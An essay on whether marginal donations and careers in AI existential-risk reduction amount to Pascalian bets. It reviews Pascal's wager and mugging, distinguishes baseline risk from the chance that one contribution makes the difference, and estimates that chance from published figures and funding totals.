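# Whether marginal donations to AI risk reduction are Pascalian bets

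## Pascal's wager, Pascal's mugging and the charge against AI giving

Some donors give money to lower the chance that artificial intelligence causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably bad, permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Their gifts pay for policy work and for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Some critics accept that the danger may be real, even large, but argue that a single donor has almost no chance of changing the outcome. They call such a gift a Pascalian bet, meaning that the only case for it is a huge payoff multiplied by a tiny or ungrounded probability. Much of the dispute is about which probabilities count as tiny.

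The term "Pascalian bet" goes back to the wager of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, by way of a modern thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. Both are puzzles about expected value.

### Expected value and the wager

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a game that costs $1 to play and pays $3 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The player ends up either $2 ahead or $1 behind, each with probability one half, so the expected value of playing is (2 × ½) + (−1 × ½) = ½, or fifty cents. Not playing is worth zero, so a person who maximises expected value plays. If heads paid only $2, the expected value of playing would also be zero, and she would do just as well not to play.

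One familiar argument for following this rule is that in the long run, over many plays, average winnings are overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected value. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that this argument depends on which gambles come along. If a bet wins so rarely that nobody will ever see it win, people who keep taking it are overwhelmingly likely to end up worse off than people who refuse. Defending the rule for such bets requires another argument, and the usual one derives the rule from axioms about consistent preferences.

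In the unfinished notes that became the *Pensées*, Pascal argues that believing in God is the better gamble, without trying to prove that God exists. He first treats the odds as even, then notices that they hardly matter because one of the prizes is infinite. Let *p* be the probability that God exists, and let *f* be the finite value of a believer's life if God does not. The expected value of wagering for God is (∞ × *p*) + *f* × (1 − *p*), which is infinite for any ordinary *p* above zero. On Pascal's assumptions, wagering against God can yield only finite value, so wagering for God is infinitely better whether the probability that God exists is one in a trillion or one in two.

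Philosophers have raised several objections to Pascal's wager. A strict atheist may give God's existence a probability of zero. Infinite value may not make sense. And some of the many possible gods might offer an infinite reward for the opposite bet. If the wager were the only problem, most people who favor expected value reasoning could dismiss it as a puzzle about infinity.

### The mugging

Pascal's mugging replaces the infinite stakes of Pascal's wager with very large finite ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, introduced it in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if he doesn't get it, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th power, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, three to the power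 of three and so on, about 7.6 trillion layers high. The mugger's number has one more arrow.

A sensible person thinks the threat absurdly improbable, but on one respected way of assigning probabilities, the stakes can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, gives each hypothesis a starting probability that halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program describing it. Magic powers take a long program to describe, so the threat starts out very improbable, but specifying 3↑↑↑↑3 adds little to the program's length. Another arrow adds only a few bits, yet raises the stakes by more than anyone could write out in digits. Yudkowsky gives the example of a probability written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible is long, then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

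His worry was about AI, not charity. A person would dismiss the threat, but he feared that an AI built to act on expected value would take it seriously, and that far-fetched threats would then govern everything it did. He would not pay the five dollars himself and said he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality, but he also said he had no satisfactory account of what was wrong with paying.

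Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, turned the threat into a promise and used more modest numbers in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). The paper is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Pascal out of his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the man keeps a promise at perhaps one in a thousand, so the mugger offers him 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal doubts the man has that much money, and replies that a bigger promise is also less believable. The mugger then claims magical powers that let him grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will deliver, at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives an expected return of 100. Pascal hands over the wallet because he has admitted to maximising expected value.

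Nearly everyone thinks Pascal shouldn't have handed over his wallet. But someone who maximises expected value will struggle to say where he went wrong, since the objections to infinite prizes no longer apply and the arithmetic is correct. Assigning a lower probability doesn't obviously help either. Kosonen notes that if Pascal gives any chance above zero to the mugger being able and willing to deliver whatever he promises, the mugger can promise more, unless there is a limit to how good an outcome can be. So maximising expected value seems to require giving your money to whoever promises the most.

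Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that trades of this kind are always worth accepting. On this view, any sure good, however large, is worse than a chance, however tiny, of some sufficiently greater good. The term describes a view about risk, not a temperament, so a mild and tentative person can be a fanatic in this sense.

### How the charge reached AI giving

Four years after the dialogue, Bostrom published a calculation that critics have set beside the mugging ever since. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimated that the future could hold 10⁵² human lives of a hundred years each, if people learn to travel between the stars and to run minds on computers. Suppose that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right. Even then, he wrote, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred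 billion times as much as a billion lives. That comes to 10²⁰ lives. (Multiplying his inputs gives 10³⁰, which is ten billion times more. That so large a gap makes no difference to the conclusion is some measure of how thoroughly the stakes swamp everything else.)

A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10⁻²⁰, and Pascal gave the mugger odds ten thousand times better. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, understandably finds a "decidedly fanatical tinge" in this way of arguing, and expects anyone who recoils from far-fetched gambles to recoil here too. Bostrom's calculation, however, concerns how small a reduction in risk would still be worth having. It does not estimate what any actual project or donor achieves, so a reader can accept every step of it and still think that real projects do far better than 10⁻²⁰.

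Press coverage of the argument mostly lost that distinction. In the summer of 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, went to a conference of effective altruists, people who try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. He had expected to hear about global poverty and farm animals, but many of them wanted to talk about AI. His article, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), made the charge explicitly. When he questioned the focus on AI, he reported, the common response was that even a very, very small chance of reducing the risk outweighs global poverty, given 10⁵² possible future people. He answered with the example of a wizard who says that humanity is about to go extinct unless someone gives him $10 for a spell. By the same reasoning, he argued, one should pay the wizard, even at odds of one in ten quintillion. The blog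 post *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reprints the passage.

Matthews's second, separate complaint was that the probabilities are made up. A $1,000 donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, might lower the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, which would make it a bargain, or by a number with dozens more zeros after the decimal point, which would make it worthless. He did not believe anyone could tell which. The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Alexander, 2015). He put the probability of a tornado, a meteorite strike, a terrorist bomb, a tied presidential election and two lottery wins all happening at about 10⁻⁶⁵, and pointed out that Matthews's lower figure (10⁻⁶⁶, by Alexander's count) made a useful donation even less likely. On the first complaint, he agreed that arguments from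 minuscule chances were philosophically shaky, but said that people in the AI risk movement neither depended on them nor used them very often.

So the two men disagreed about what people concerned about AI actually said. Both may have been right. An argument that holds however low the chance of success is easy to fall back on in casual conversation at a conference, whatever the specialists' own reasons are. It also appeals to journalists. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a long profile of Bostrom in *The New Yorker* that November, explained the billionth-of-a-billionth calculation and said it implied that even the tiniest step against extinction is "near-infinitely valuable".

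By 2015, people were using the term "Pascal's mugging" more loosely than in the original thought experiment. The forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) complained of a "bastardized version" that covered any argument with low probabilities and huge stakes. In the original, the probability is absurdly small and the mugger can raise the payoff at will. A one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping an epidemic has neither feature, though it might count as a mugging in the looser usage.

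*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) brings Pascal's mugging closer to real arguments about existential risk by rewriting the dialogue so that the mugger no longer needs magic. In a pub, he asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint and makes his case from research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential. He argues that everyday actions have some infinitesimal chance of affecting that future, which is enough to justify buying the pint for a person who maximises expected value. This case is harder to dismiss than that of Bostrom's mugger, who says he comes from the Seventh Dimension, because serious people think the vast future it describes is possible.

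The most common reply in defense of AI giving is that the risk isn't small. The forum post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes this argument. Its writer asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within ten years. The answers were 10%, 20%, 50% and occasionally 99%, and nobody gave a figure like one in a sextillion. The writer's own guess was about 1%, roughly the share of people who have red hair, and people reason about chances of that size all the time.

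This is a fair answer to some critics. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow, who titled an April 2026 essay *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, doubts that current techniques will lead to intelligence at all, so his disagreement is about how likely the danger is. The same is true of part of Matthews's disagreement with the movement. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says he was plainly wrong in 2015 to dismiss AI, which he had considered speculative and which has since arrived. His retraction is about whether AI would matter. He does not return to the wizard, and nothing that has happened since 2015 strengthens or weakens the wizard's logic.

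But this reply doesn't answer a critic who already accepts the danger. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) argues that what matters is the chance that the donor makes the difference. Some defenders had recognized this earlier. Robert Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared AI safety work to voting, or to adding one more researcher to the search for a malaria cure. In *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, Wiblin (2015) wrote that most people in the field think their chances of affecting the outcome are "entirely macroscopic", which does address the critic's objection if they are right.

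### The charge as an argument

Put as carefully as its critics could wish, the case against a marginal donation, one more gift on top of what everyone else already gives, runs like this:

1. One gift almost certainly changes nothing about whether a catastrophe happens.
2. Only the vastness of the stakes speaks in favour of making it.
3. People should refuse bets that almost certainly achieve nothing and that only vast stakes speak for.
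4. So the donor should not make the gift.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and none of them is about the baseline risk, which is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe if the donor does nothing. A critic can put this risk at one in five, or one in two, and still reach (4).

The sections below test each premise. The first seems true, since hardly any single gift changes the outcome, but "almost certainly" covers both a gift with one chance in ten million of averting a catastrophe and a gift with one chance in 10²⁰, and a person might reasonably make only the former. The second is false if the lives of people now living are reason enough to give, without counting 10⁵² descendants. Pascal's mugging supports the third, but that premise has to be weighed against the many small risks that sensible people already pay to reduce, and against what decision theorists have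 found when they try to state a rule for ignoring long shots.

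## The chance of catastrophe and the chance of preventing it

Critics who call AI giving Pascalian all think that some probability is too small, but they don't all mean the same one. At least three come up:

- The *baseline risk* is how likely the catastrophe is without the donor's gift.
- The *difference-making probability* is the probability that her donation or career turns a catastrophe into a non-catastrophe, minus the probability that it does the reverse.
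- The *probability of a vast future* is the chance that humanity, having avoided the catastrophe, goes on to produce the enormous populations in calculations like Bostrom's.

The baseline risk and the difference-making probability are related, but only loosely. Write *r* for the baseline risk. Let *a* be the chance that the gift prevents a catastrophe, supposing one would otherwise happen, and let *b* be the chance that it brings one about, supposing none would otherwise happen. The difference-making probability *d* is then

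*d* = *r* × *a* − (1 − *r*) × *b*.

Since *a* can't exceed 1, *d* can't exceed *r*. So if the baseline risk is tiny, the difference-making probability is tiny too. But that probability can also be tiny when the baseline risk is large. If *r* is one half and *a* is one in a trillion, the donor's chance of making the difference is at most one in two trillion.

If the risk were negligible, that would therefore be a serious objection to giving, but showing that the risk is large answers only that objection. Kosonen, interviewed in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, uses the name "Low Risks Argument" for the complaint that existential risks are too improbable to bother with. It is one of three arguments from small probabilities that she answers separately, and a high baseline risk is a good answer to it.

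A high baseline risk can even be evidence that *a* is low. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 99% because she thinks the problem is close to unsolvable should also expect her own work to achieve little.

### God's coin

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made the point with a story in April 2026. Everybody knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time. If it lands heads, everyone goes to heaven, and if it lands tails, everyone goes to hell. In a dark alley, a stranger tells you that he will make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a bajillion, but he reminds you that the coin will settle the fate of 10 bajillion people.

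You say that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging. The stranger replies that it can't be, because the outcome he is offering to prevent, hell, has a 50% chance of happening.

Nobody should find that convincing, and the argument needs little more than this:

1. The baseline risk in the story is 50%.
2. The stranger's offer is still a Pascal's mugging.
3. So a high baseline risk doesn't stop an offer to reduce it from being a Pascal's mugging.

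According to Thornley, the case is a mugging because handing over the wallet has only a tiny chance of sending people to heaven who would otherwise have gone to hell. In the notation above, *r* is one half, *a* is one in a bajillion, and *d* is half of *a*. With 10 bajillion people at stake, handing over the wallet saves five people from hell in expectation, so expected value favors doing it. If the coin were certain to land tails, the baseline risk *r* would be 1, but *d* would only double and would still be tiny.

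One reader said he might hand over the wallet, because a world where God flips such coins is so strange that he would no longer trust his judgment about it. But he conceded that the example doesn't need God. The offer is still a mugging if the coin is replaced by an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth.

Another reader pointed out a more important difference. The stranger either fixes the coin or does nothing, but people who work on AI safety can make things worse. Many of them believe that some respected projects in their own field do, though they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that the calculation has to include the chance of causing a catastrophe. At a baseline risk of 10%, the formula multiplies *a* by 0.1 and *b* by 0.9, so a chance of doing harm one ninth as large as the chance of doing good cancels the benefit. A high baseline risk does help the donor here, since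 it leaves fewer cases in which she could cause a catastrophe that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

The story shows that one popular reply fails, but not that giving to AI safety is like paying the stranger, and Thornley doesn't think it is. The stranger has no known means of influencing a coin toss, while people change laws and research programmes all the time in ways everyone understands. Thornley thinks the chance that you personally avert a catastrophe is high, or at least high enough. How AI turns out is still far from decided, and you can influence the presidents and company heads who will decide it through people you know, because you are at most about four degrees of separation from them.

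This is the weakest part of the post. Most people are about four steps from a president on every other subject too, and most of their influence is presumably lost along the way. Showing that the probability is higher than one in a bajillion also doesn't establish much. A reader asked Thornley for an actual estimate, and asked how high it would have to be to justify a whole career rather than a small precaution like wearing a seatbelt. Those seem like the right questions. Another reader offered some support from experience, saying that policymakers and their staff are fairly easy to meet, that many already distrust the big technology companies, and that the issue doesn't yet divide the parties. That is encouraging for people willing to ask for a meeting, but the implications for donors are less clear.

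### Whether the question is about society or about one person

When Thornley's post appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter defended the reply that Thornley was attacking. In the commenter's experience, people who say "it can't be a mugging, the risk is high" are usually answering sceptics who grant that strong action against AI risk is possible, but who have heard much more about the stakes than about why anyone should expect a disaster. These sceptics suspect that the argument rests entirely on the stakes, so telling them that the risk is high does answer them. The commenter added that these arguments are typically about what society or the US government should do, and seldom about whether the person speaking should change jobs.

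Thornley had mostly met the reply in a different setting, where individuals worried that they were being mugged into working on AI safety. After some back and forth, the two agreed that the reply leaves out a premise, and that the missing premise depends on who is supposed to act:

- *For society:* if the risk is high, then the world can avert it.
- *For an individual:* if the risk is high, then you can avert it.

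"Can avert" here means "has a more than tiny chance of averting". Thornley thought the premise about the world was uncontroversial enough to leave unstated, but considered the premise about you far too doubtful to omit.

They were right to treat the two differently. Unlike asteroids, AI systems exist only because people build them, and the companies and governments involved could together slow the work down, inspect it or stop it. They may well not do so, but it would be odd to give them only a one-in-a-trillion chance of affecting the result if they tried. The commenter on LessWrong thought the world could greatly reduce the risk, but allowed that this wasn't certain. An individual can only add a little to what many others are doing, and her contribution matters only if the outcome would have been different without it.

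Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, gives some idea of how far apart the chance of catastrophe and the chance of preventing it can be. He first asks how much humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years if it devoted all its time and resources to that goal, and takes one percentage point as a very safe lower bound. He then works out what share of that effort a million dollars would buy, which gives a probability 500 billion times smaller. Tarsney considers this much too pessimistic as an estimate of what a donor achieves, and the exact figure is not reliable. But the danger is the same in both steps, and the probabilities differ only because the first is for all of humanity and the second is for one donor.

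The two premises aren't independent, though. A donor usually works through larger actors: her gift lets an organisation do something it otherwise couldn't, the organisation's work changes what a government or company does, and that change prevents a catastrophe. She couldn't help prevent a catastrophe that the world as a whole was unable to prevent. Her case therefore needs the premise about the world, but that premise isn't enough, because each step between her gift and the final decision has some chance of failing.

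### The same exchange in 2022

One reader objected that Thornley was attacking a straw man, because everyone the reader knew who declined to give to AI safety already doubted that they could influence the outcome. That may be true of the sceptics, but advocates of AI safety sometimes based their case on the baseline risk.

In *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"* (2022), Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, wanted effective altruists to stop opening with moral philosophy. He thought two claims were enough to support most of their practical conclusions: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and that engineered or natural pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. (His own figure for AI was 10 to 20%.) Neither claim is about what anyone can do to reduce the danger.

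One commenter wrote that people may dismiss the work because even large resources can reduce the risk only very slightly, so besides saying that 1% is quite high, you have to show that "we can meaningfully reduce this 1%". Nanda called this fair and guessed that the movement's collective effort could cut the risk by perhaps a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%. He also gave an illustration, using numbers he said he had made up, in which the risk is one in a thousand, each extra person has a one-in-a-million chance of making the decrease, and ten thousand people work on it. Multiplying the first two numbers gives each person one chance in a billion, and all ten thousand people together have one chance in 100,000.

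Nanda answered the question about tractability for the group as a whole. This was reasonable, since the commenter had asked what "we" can do. The commenter also said that AI safety should be a top priority anyway. But Nanda's answer doesn't settle whether a single person can use the group's probability when deciding what to do, which depends on how small contributions add up.

Another reader objected to the claim that a 1% chance of AI catastrophe "is not a Pascal's Mugging", arguing that the relevant figure is the chance that your own efforts make a marginal difference, which is vastly lower and may come close to a mugging. This reader reasoned that each person who works on climate change can make it slightly less bad, whereas extinction is all or nothing. There must be some threshold of money and effort below which humanity dies out and above which it survives, so your contribution counts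 only if it moves the total past that threshold. The same reader thought that paying Pascal's mugger was probably rational, but felt lucky not to be that rational.

The contrast with climate change explains why AI safety work is so unlikely to make a difference, but extinction isn't the only all-or-nothing outcome. Other readers pointed to elections, which a candidate either wins or loses, and to meat companies, which probably adjust production in large steps. If a low chance of changing the outcome is enough to make AI safety work Pascalian, a lot of ordinary political activity looks Pascalian too.

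Even careful defenders of AI risk reduction switch between the chance of catastrophe and the chance of preventing it. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, says that Pascalian worries are unlikely to apply to attempts to reduce a baseline risk of one in ten or one in a hundred. Taken alone, this claim cites the chance of catastrophe, when the worry is about the chance of preventing it. But Lewis also allows for a lower likelihood of success and stresses that the marginal effect of each contribution to safety is usually very small, so his argument doesn't depend on confusing the two probabilities.

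### A third small probability

The forum post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* shows how easily a writer can switch between these two probabilities. Its writer begins by mocking people who would act on a one-in-a-sextillion chance of positively influencing the future, which is a difference-making probability. But to show that AI safety workers don't reason this way, the writer collected their figures for the chance of extinction, which is a baseline risk.

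The writer's analogy obscures the difference between the chance of a catastrophe and the chance that a donation prevents it. Suppose the local library gives out free ice cream one day a week, and you can't remember which day. Nobody would call it Pascalian to drop by and check. But the chance that there is ice cream is also the chance that your trip gets you some. With AI, catastrophe can be very likely while your donation almost certainly makes no difference.

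The post's argument is stronger than this suggests, because its conclusions are about regulation. It calls for heavy oversight of any technology that might drive humanity extinct, and for a ban on deploying advanced AI that nobody has verified to be safe. Governments would have to do both, so the argument needs only the premise about the chance of catastrophe. One commenter, who works in AI safety, gave a better argument that individual efforts are Pascalian, which is that a typical person can change the risk only by a vanishingly small amount, even if the risk itself is larger than that.

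Another commenter thought the writer had missed what critics find suspicious. In the commenter's view, the small probability is the chance that the future will contain septillions of people, and a high risk of extinction soon makes that chance even smaller. Large estimates of AI risk therefore strengthen the comparison with Pascal. The commenter agreed that people should care a lot about a 10% chance of extinction whatever they think of the distant future, but said the criticism applied to the further claim that existential risk is so astronomically important that even a slight reduction beats every other cause.

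This is a good objection to that claim, but the part about high risk is only half right. The donor's gift makes the difference in the cases where it prevents the catastrophe, so she needs to know how likely a vast future is *once humanity has survived AI*. A 50% risk from AI halves the overall chance of a vast future but doesn't change that conditional chance. Repeated danger on this scale would lower it. At a 20% risk every century, humanity has about an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries and about one chance in five billion of lasting a hundred. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad calculates that if every century is equally valuable and the risk stays at 20%, the expected value of the entire future is only four times the value of a single century, compared with nearly a thousand times if the risk stays at 0.1%.

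A high risk today reduces the value of preventing a catastrophe if the risk will stay high for centuries, but not if it belongs to a dangerous period that humanity might get through. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for such a period. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that his argument works only if there is almost no chance of reducing the risk to nearly zero, which is hard to justify. A donor who gives for the sake of people alive today doesn't need to settle that dispute, but she still needs some reason to think that her gift could make the difference.

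## How likely one donation or career is to change the outcome

Nobody can observe the probability that one donation or career changes the outcome, so anyone estimating it has to start from quantities that are easier to guess. The effect of $1 billion on AI risk is hard to guess, but slightly easier than the effect of $10,000. The usual method is therefore to estimate how much the larger sum would reduce the risk and credit the donor with a proportional share of that reduction.

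Let *r* be the baseline risk, as before. Suppose that extra spending of *M* dollars would remove a fraction *f* of that risk, after subtracting any risk that the spending adds. If a donor gives *g* dollars, and they do as much as the average dollar in *M*, her difference-making probability is

*d* = *r* × *f* × (*g* / *M*).

The last factor usually lowers the estimate the most. A gift of $10,000 is one part in 100,000 of $1 billion. Even if the full billion were certain to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise be certain to happen, the formula would put her chance of changing the outcome at only 1 in 100,000.

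### Three cases for a $10,000 gift

The best-known figures come from Greaves and MacAskill (2021). *The case for strong longtermism* argues that effects on the far future are what matters most about our actions today. They aimed for numbers that a sceptic would find hard to reject. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% or more over the coming century, and assumed that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would reduce that chance by at least 1% relative to its existing level. On those figures, $1 billion lowers the risk by at least one in 100,000, and $10,000 lowers it by at least one in 10 billion.

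The table lists their lower bounds alongside two illustrations, which only show how much the answer changes with the inputs and are not anyone's estimates.

| Case | *r* | *f* | *M* | *d* for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill's lower bounds | 0.1% | 1% | $1 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| Middle illustration | 10% | 10% | $10 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Optimistic illustration | 20% | 10% | $1 billion | 1 in 5 million |

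Removing a tenth of the risk for $10 billion is the same rate as removing a hundredth for $1 billion. So the middle illustration uses Greaves and MacAskill's assumption about what money achieves, and differs only in assuming the risk is a hundred times higher. A reader who accepts their guess about spending but thinks the baseline risk is 10% should put the chance of changing the outcome at 1 in 100 million.

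In a passage on fanaticism in their 2021 working paper, Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $10 billion reduces the risk by one in 100,000, and conclude that a $10,000 contribution reduces it by one in ten billion. Those figures give one in 100 billion. Their main estimate attributes the same reduction to $1 billion, which does give one in ten billion, so the $10 billion figure probably has an extra zero by mistake.

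They also describe a case they consider unreasonably gloomy, in which the risk is 0.001% and spending $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk. A $10,000 donation would then have a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of changing the outcome. That is still ten times the chance that Matthews suggested in 2015 would make a donation a bargain, after scaling his $1,000 gift up to $10,000.

### Risk and money in 2026

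There was little evidence for *r* in 2021. Greaves and MacAskill cited a survey of 352 AI researchers and a much older survey of people at a conference on global catastrophic risks, each with a median of 5%, and took expert opinion to range from 1% to 10%. The more recent economics paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* says many experts think the catastrophic risk over the next decade or two is at least 0.3%, which is three times the 2021 lower bound of 0.1% for a whole century. The AI safety workers' estimates of 10%, 20% and 50% were far higher.

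The input that matters least is *r*. It can't exceed 1, and raising it from 5% to 50% improves the donor's chances only tenfold, or less if the same pessimism leads her to expect less from safety work. Similarly, the economics paper finds that spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce the danger could be worthwhile, depending on how effective the spending is (*f*). Surveys about the danger don't measure *f*.

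Spending on AI safety has changed much more than the risk estimates. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that the only major foundation focused on AI safety, Open Philanthropy, was spending under $30 million a year on it. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and building up the field, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The figure for 2025 was $351 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest kept by a platform for funding small projects.

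The bulletin's entries add up to about $570 million from all the listed funders in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. The 2026 total overstates spending on AI risk because it counts some money twice, when one funder gives to another, and includes Coefficient's whole $1 billion allocation for catastrophic risks. It also includes $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme covers biological threats and the effects of AI on young people as well. Even allowing for this, a sum that would have covered the largest funder's spending for more than thirty years at its 2021 rate would now cover the whole field's for between six months and a year.

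This makes the optimistic illustration hard to believe. If the next $1 billion would remove a tenth of the risk, then the money given in 2026 alone should remove about a fifth of it. Coefficient's head of grantmaking on AI safety and biosecurity thinks that transformative AI may arrive soon and that "the world isn't ready for it", which suggests they don't see the risk falling that fast.

### Diminishing returns

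The formula treats every dollar in *M* as equally useful. Greaves and MacAskill think a small gift is more likely to do better than its proportional share of a large increase, because sensible funders pay for the best projects first and a small gift arrives while the better projects still need money. They accept that small gifts could instead do worse, as critics sometimes suspect, because a problem this large might need a lot of money before any of it has an effect.

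The size of this correction depends on how risk falls as spending rises. If each doubling of the field's yearly spending removes the same amount of risk, then at the starting level of $1.85 billion, a small gift reduces risk about 1.25 times as much per dollar as an extra $1 billion would, and nearly three times as much as an extra $10 billion. The chance in the middle illustration would rise from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 34 million, which is a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

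On the same curve, old estimates greatly overstate the effect of a donation today. In 2015, 80,000 Hours estimated that about $10 million a year was spent on AI safety and guessed that doubling the effort would have one chance in 10,000 of preventing a serious catastrophe. If an extra $10 million for one year could achieve that, a $10,000 gift had about one chance in 10 million of preventing the catastrophe. With the same guess about doubling but the 2026 budget, which is 185 times as large, the gift has one chance in 1.85 billion.

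That second figure shouldn't be given too much weight, because the value of a doubling has presumably changed too. Safety researchers in 2015 had to guess what dangerous systems would look like, whereas now they can run experiments on systems that companies sell. Officials also want help drafting laws. But a donor who cites a cost-effectiveness estimate from when the field was tiny should expect her own gift to do less than the estimate suggests, unless she can say what has improved.

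Money is still scarce in some parts of the field but not in others. The forum post *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which advertises jobs at Coefficient Giving, says that most of the available capital is held up because very few people can find and check projects. If a donor gives $10,000 to an organisation that Coefficient would have funded in full, her gift mainly leaves Coefficient with another $10,000 that it may not have time to spend.

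A $10,000 donation can pay for a whole small project that would otherwise not happen, rather than a hundred-thousandth of a much larger effort. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes fast grants, has made 1,276 of them, averaging about $7,200. Manifund reports that a $1 million funding round this year drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 received money. The donor still has to pick the project, and the shortage of skilled grantmakers suggests that picking well is difficult.

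One in 100 million seems a fair central guess for the chance that a carefully chosen $10,000 gift changes the outcome. This guess assumes a baseline risk well within the range that people in the field report, and a modest effect from the next $1 billion. An estimate of one in 5 million or one in 10 billion would require more extreme assumptions, but not absurd ones.

### Other published estimates

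People who compare projects often state the cost of removing one *basis point* of risk, which is a hundredth of a percentage point, or one chance in 10,000. If a basis point costs *X* dollars, a $10,000 gift removes 10,000/*X* basis points, so it has one chance in *X* of changing the outcome.

One such estimate starts with a guess at how much risk the whole AI safety community removes, then divides by the community's size to get each new researcher's share. Dividing the cost of training and supporting a researcher by that share gives a cost per basis point of risk removed, which ranges from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion with a median of about $27 million. A $10,000 gift would then have between a one in 1.8 million and a one in 1.25 billion chance of changing the outcome, with a median of about one in 27 million. An advantage of this method is that the community's total effect is large enough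 for people to have some intuition about it. But the estimate counts only the community's benefits. Its harms, such as drawing ambitious people's attention to how powerful AI might become, would have to be subtracted.

A cruder calculation sets a ceiling on what anyone should pay to reduce the risk. If the largest effort humanity could plausibly mount, with tens of millions of people working for decades, cut the risk from 100% to zero, wages would come to roughly $3 billion per basis point (0.01 percentage points), give or take a factor of eight. A project that costs much more than that per basis point couldn't eliminate the risk even if the whole world paid for it, which is a sign that the donor is facing a Pascal's mugging or that the project is very wasteful. Greaves and MacAskill's lower bounds imply $10 billion per basis point, which is above the central estimate but within its margin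 of error. Their inputs were meant to be conservative, and by this standard a donor who believed them should probably look for a better project.

Another unit is the *microdoom*, a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill's lower bounds imply 0.01 microdooms per $1 million, the middle illustration implies 1, and the optimistic one implies 20. The median from the community-wide estimate is about 4. Published figures for AI safety therefore differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands, mostly because people disagree about *f*, for which Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge there is no hard quantitative evidence.

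### Careers

The simplest way to estimate the effect of one career is to divide the risk reduction achieved by the whole field by the number of people in it. A count in September 2025 found about 1,100 people at AI safety organisations, with about 620 in technical research and 490 in policy, governance and advocacy. If together they reduce the risk by one percentage point, each has on average about a 1 in 110,000 chance of changing the outcome.

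The headcount is probably too low. It leaves out most Chinese groups and many academics who work on safety outside safety organisations, and the technical side had been growing by about a fifth each year. If the true number is now 2,000, the average falls to one in 200,000. This correction matters much less than the assumption of one percentage point, which nobody has measured.

An average can also be a poor guide to what one more person would add, or to what a typical person achieves. Three simple models, built when the field had about 350 people, show how much depends on this:

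- *Diminishing returns:* a workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, with each new person adding less than the one before. One more career is then worth 49 microdooms, or about one chance in 20,000.
- *Steady returns:* growing from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by 10 percentage points. One more career is worth about 10 microdooms, or one chance in 100,000.
- *Very unequal workers:* the existing 350 people remove 10 percentage points between them, and a tenth of them account for nine tenths of it. The mean is 286 microdooms, but the median worker manages only 31.

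These inputs are optimistic because they assume a baseline risk above 20% and a field that can remove much of it. With 1,100 people in the field, the estimate from the diminishing-returns model falls from 49 microdooms to 16, or about one chance in 63,000. The model with unequal workers is more useful to someone choosing a career. If the same inequality holds today and the field as a whole removes one percentage point of risk, the median worker has about one chance in a million of changing the outcome, about a ninth of the average.

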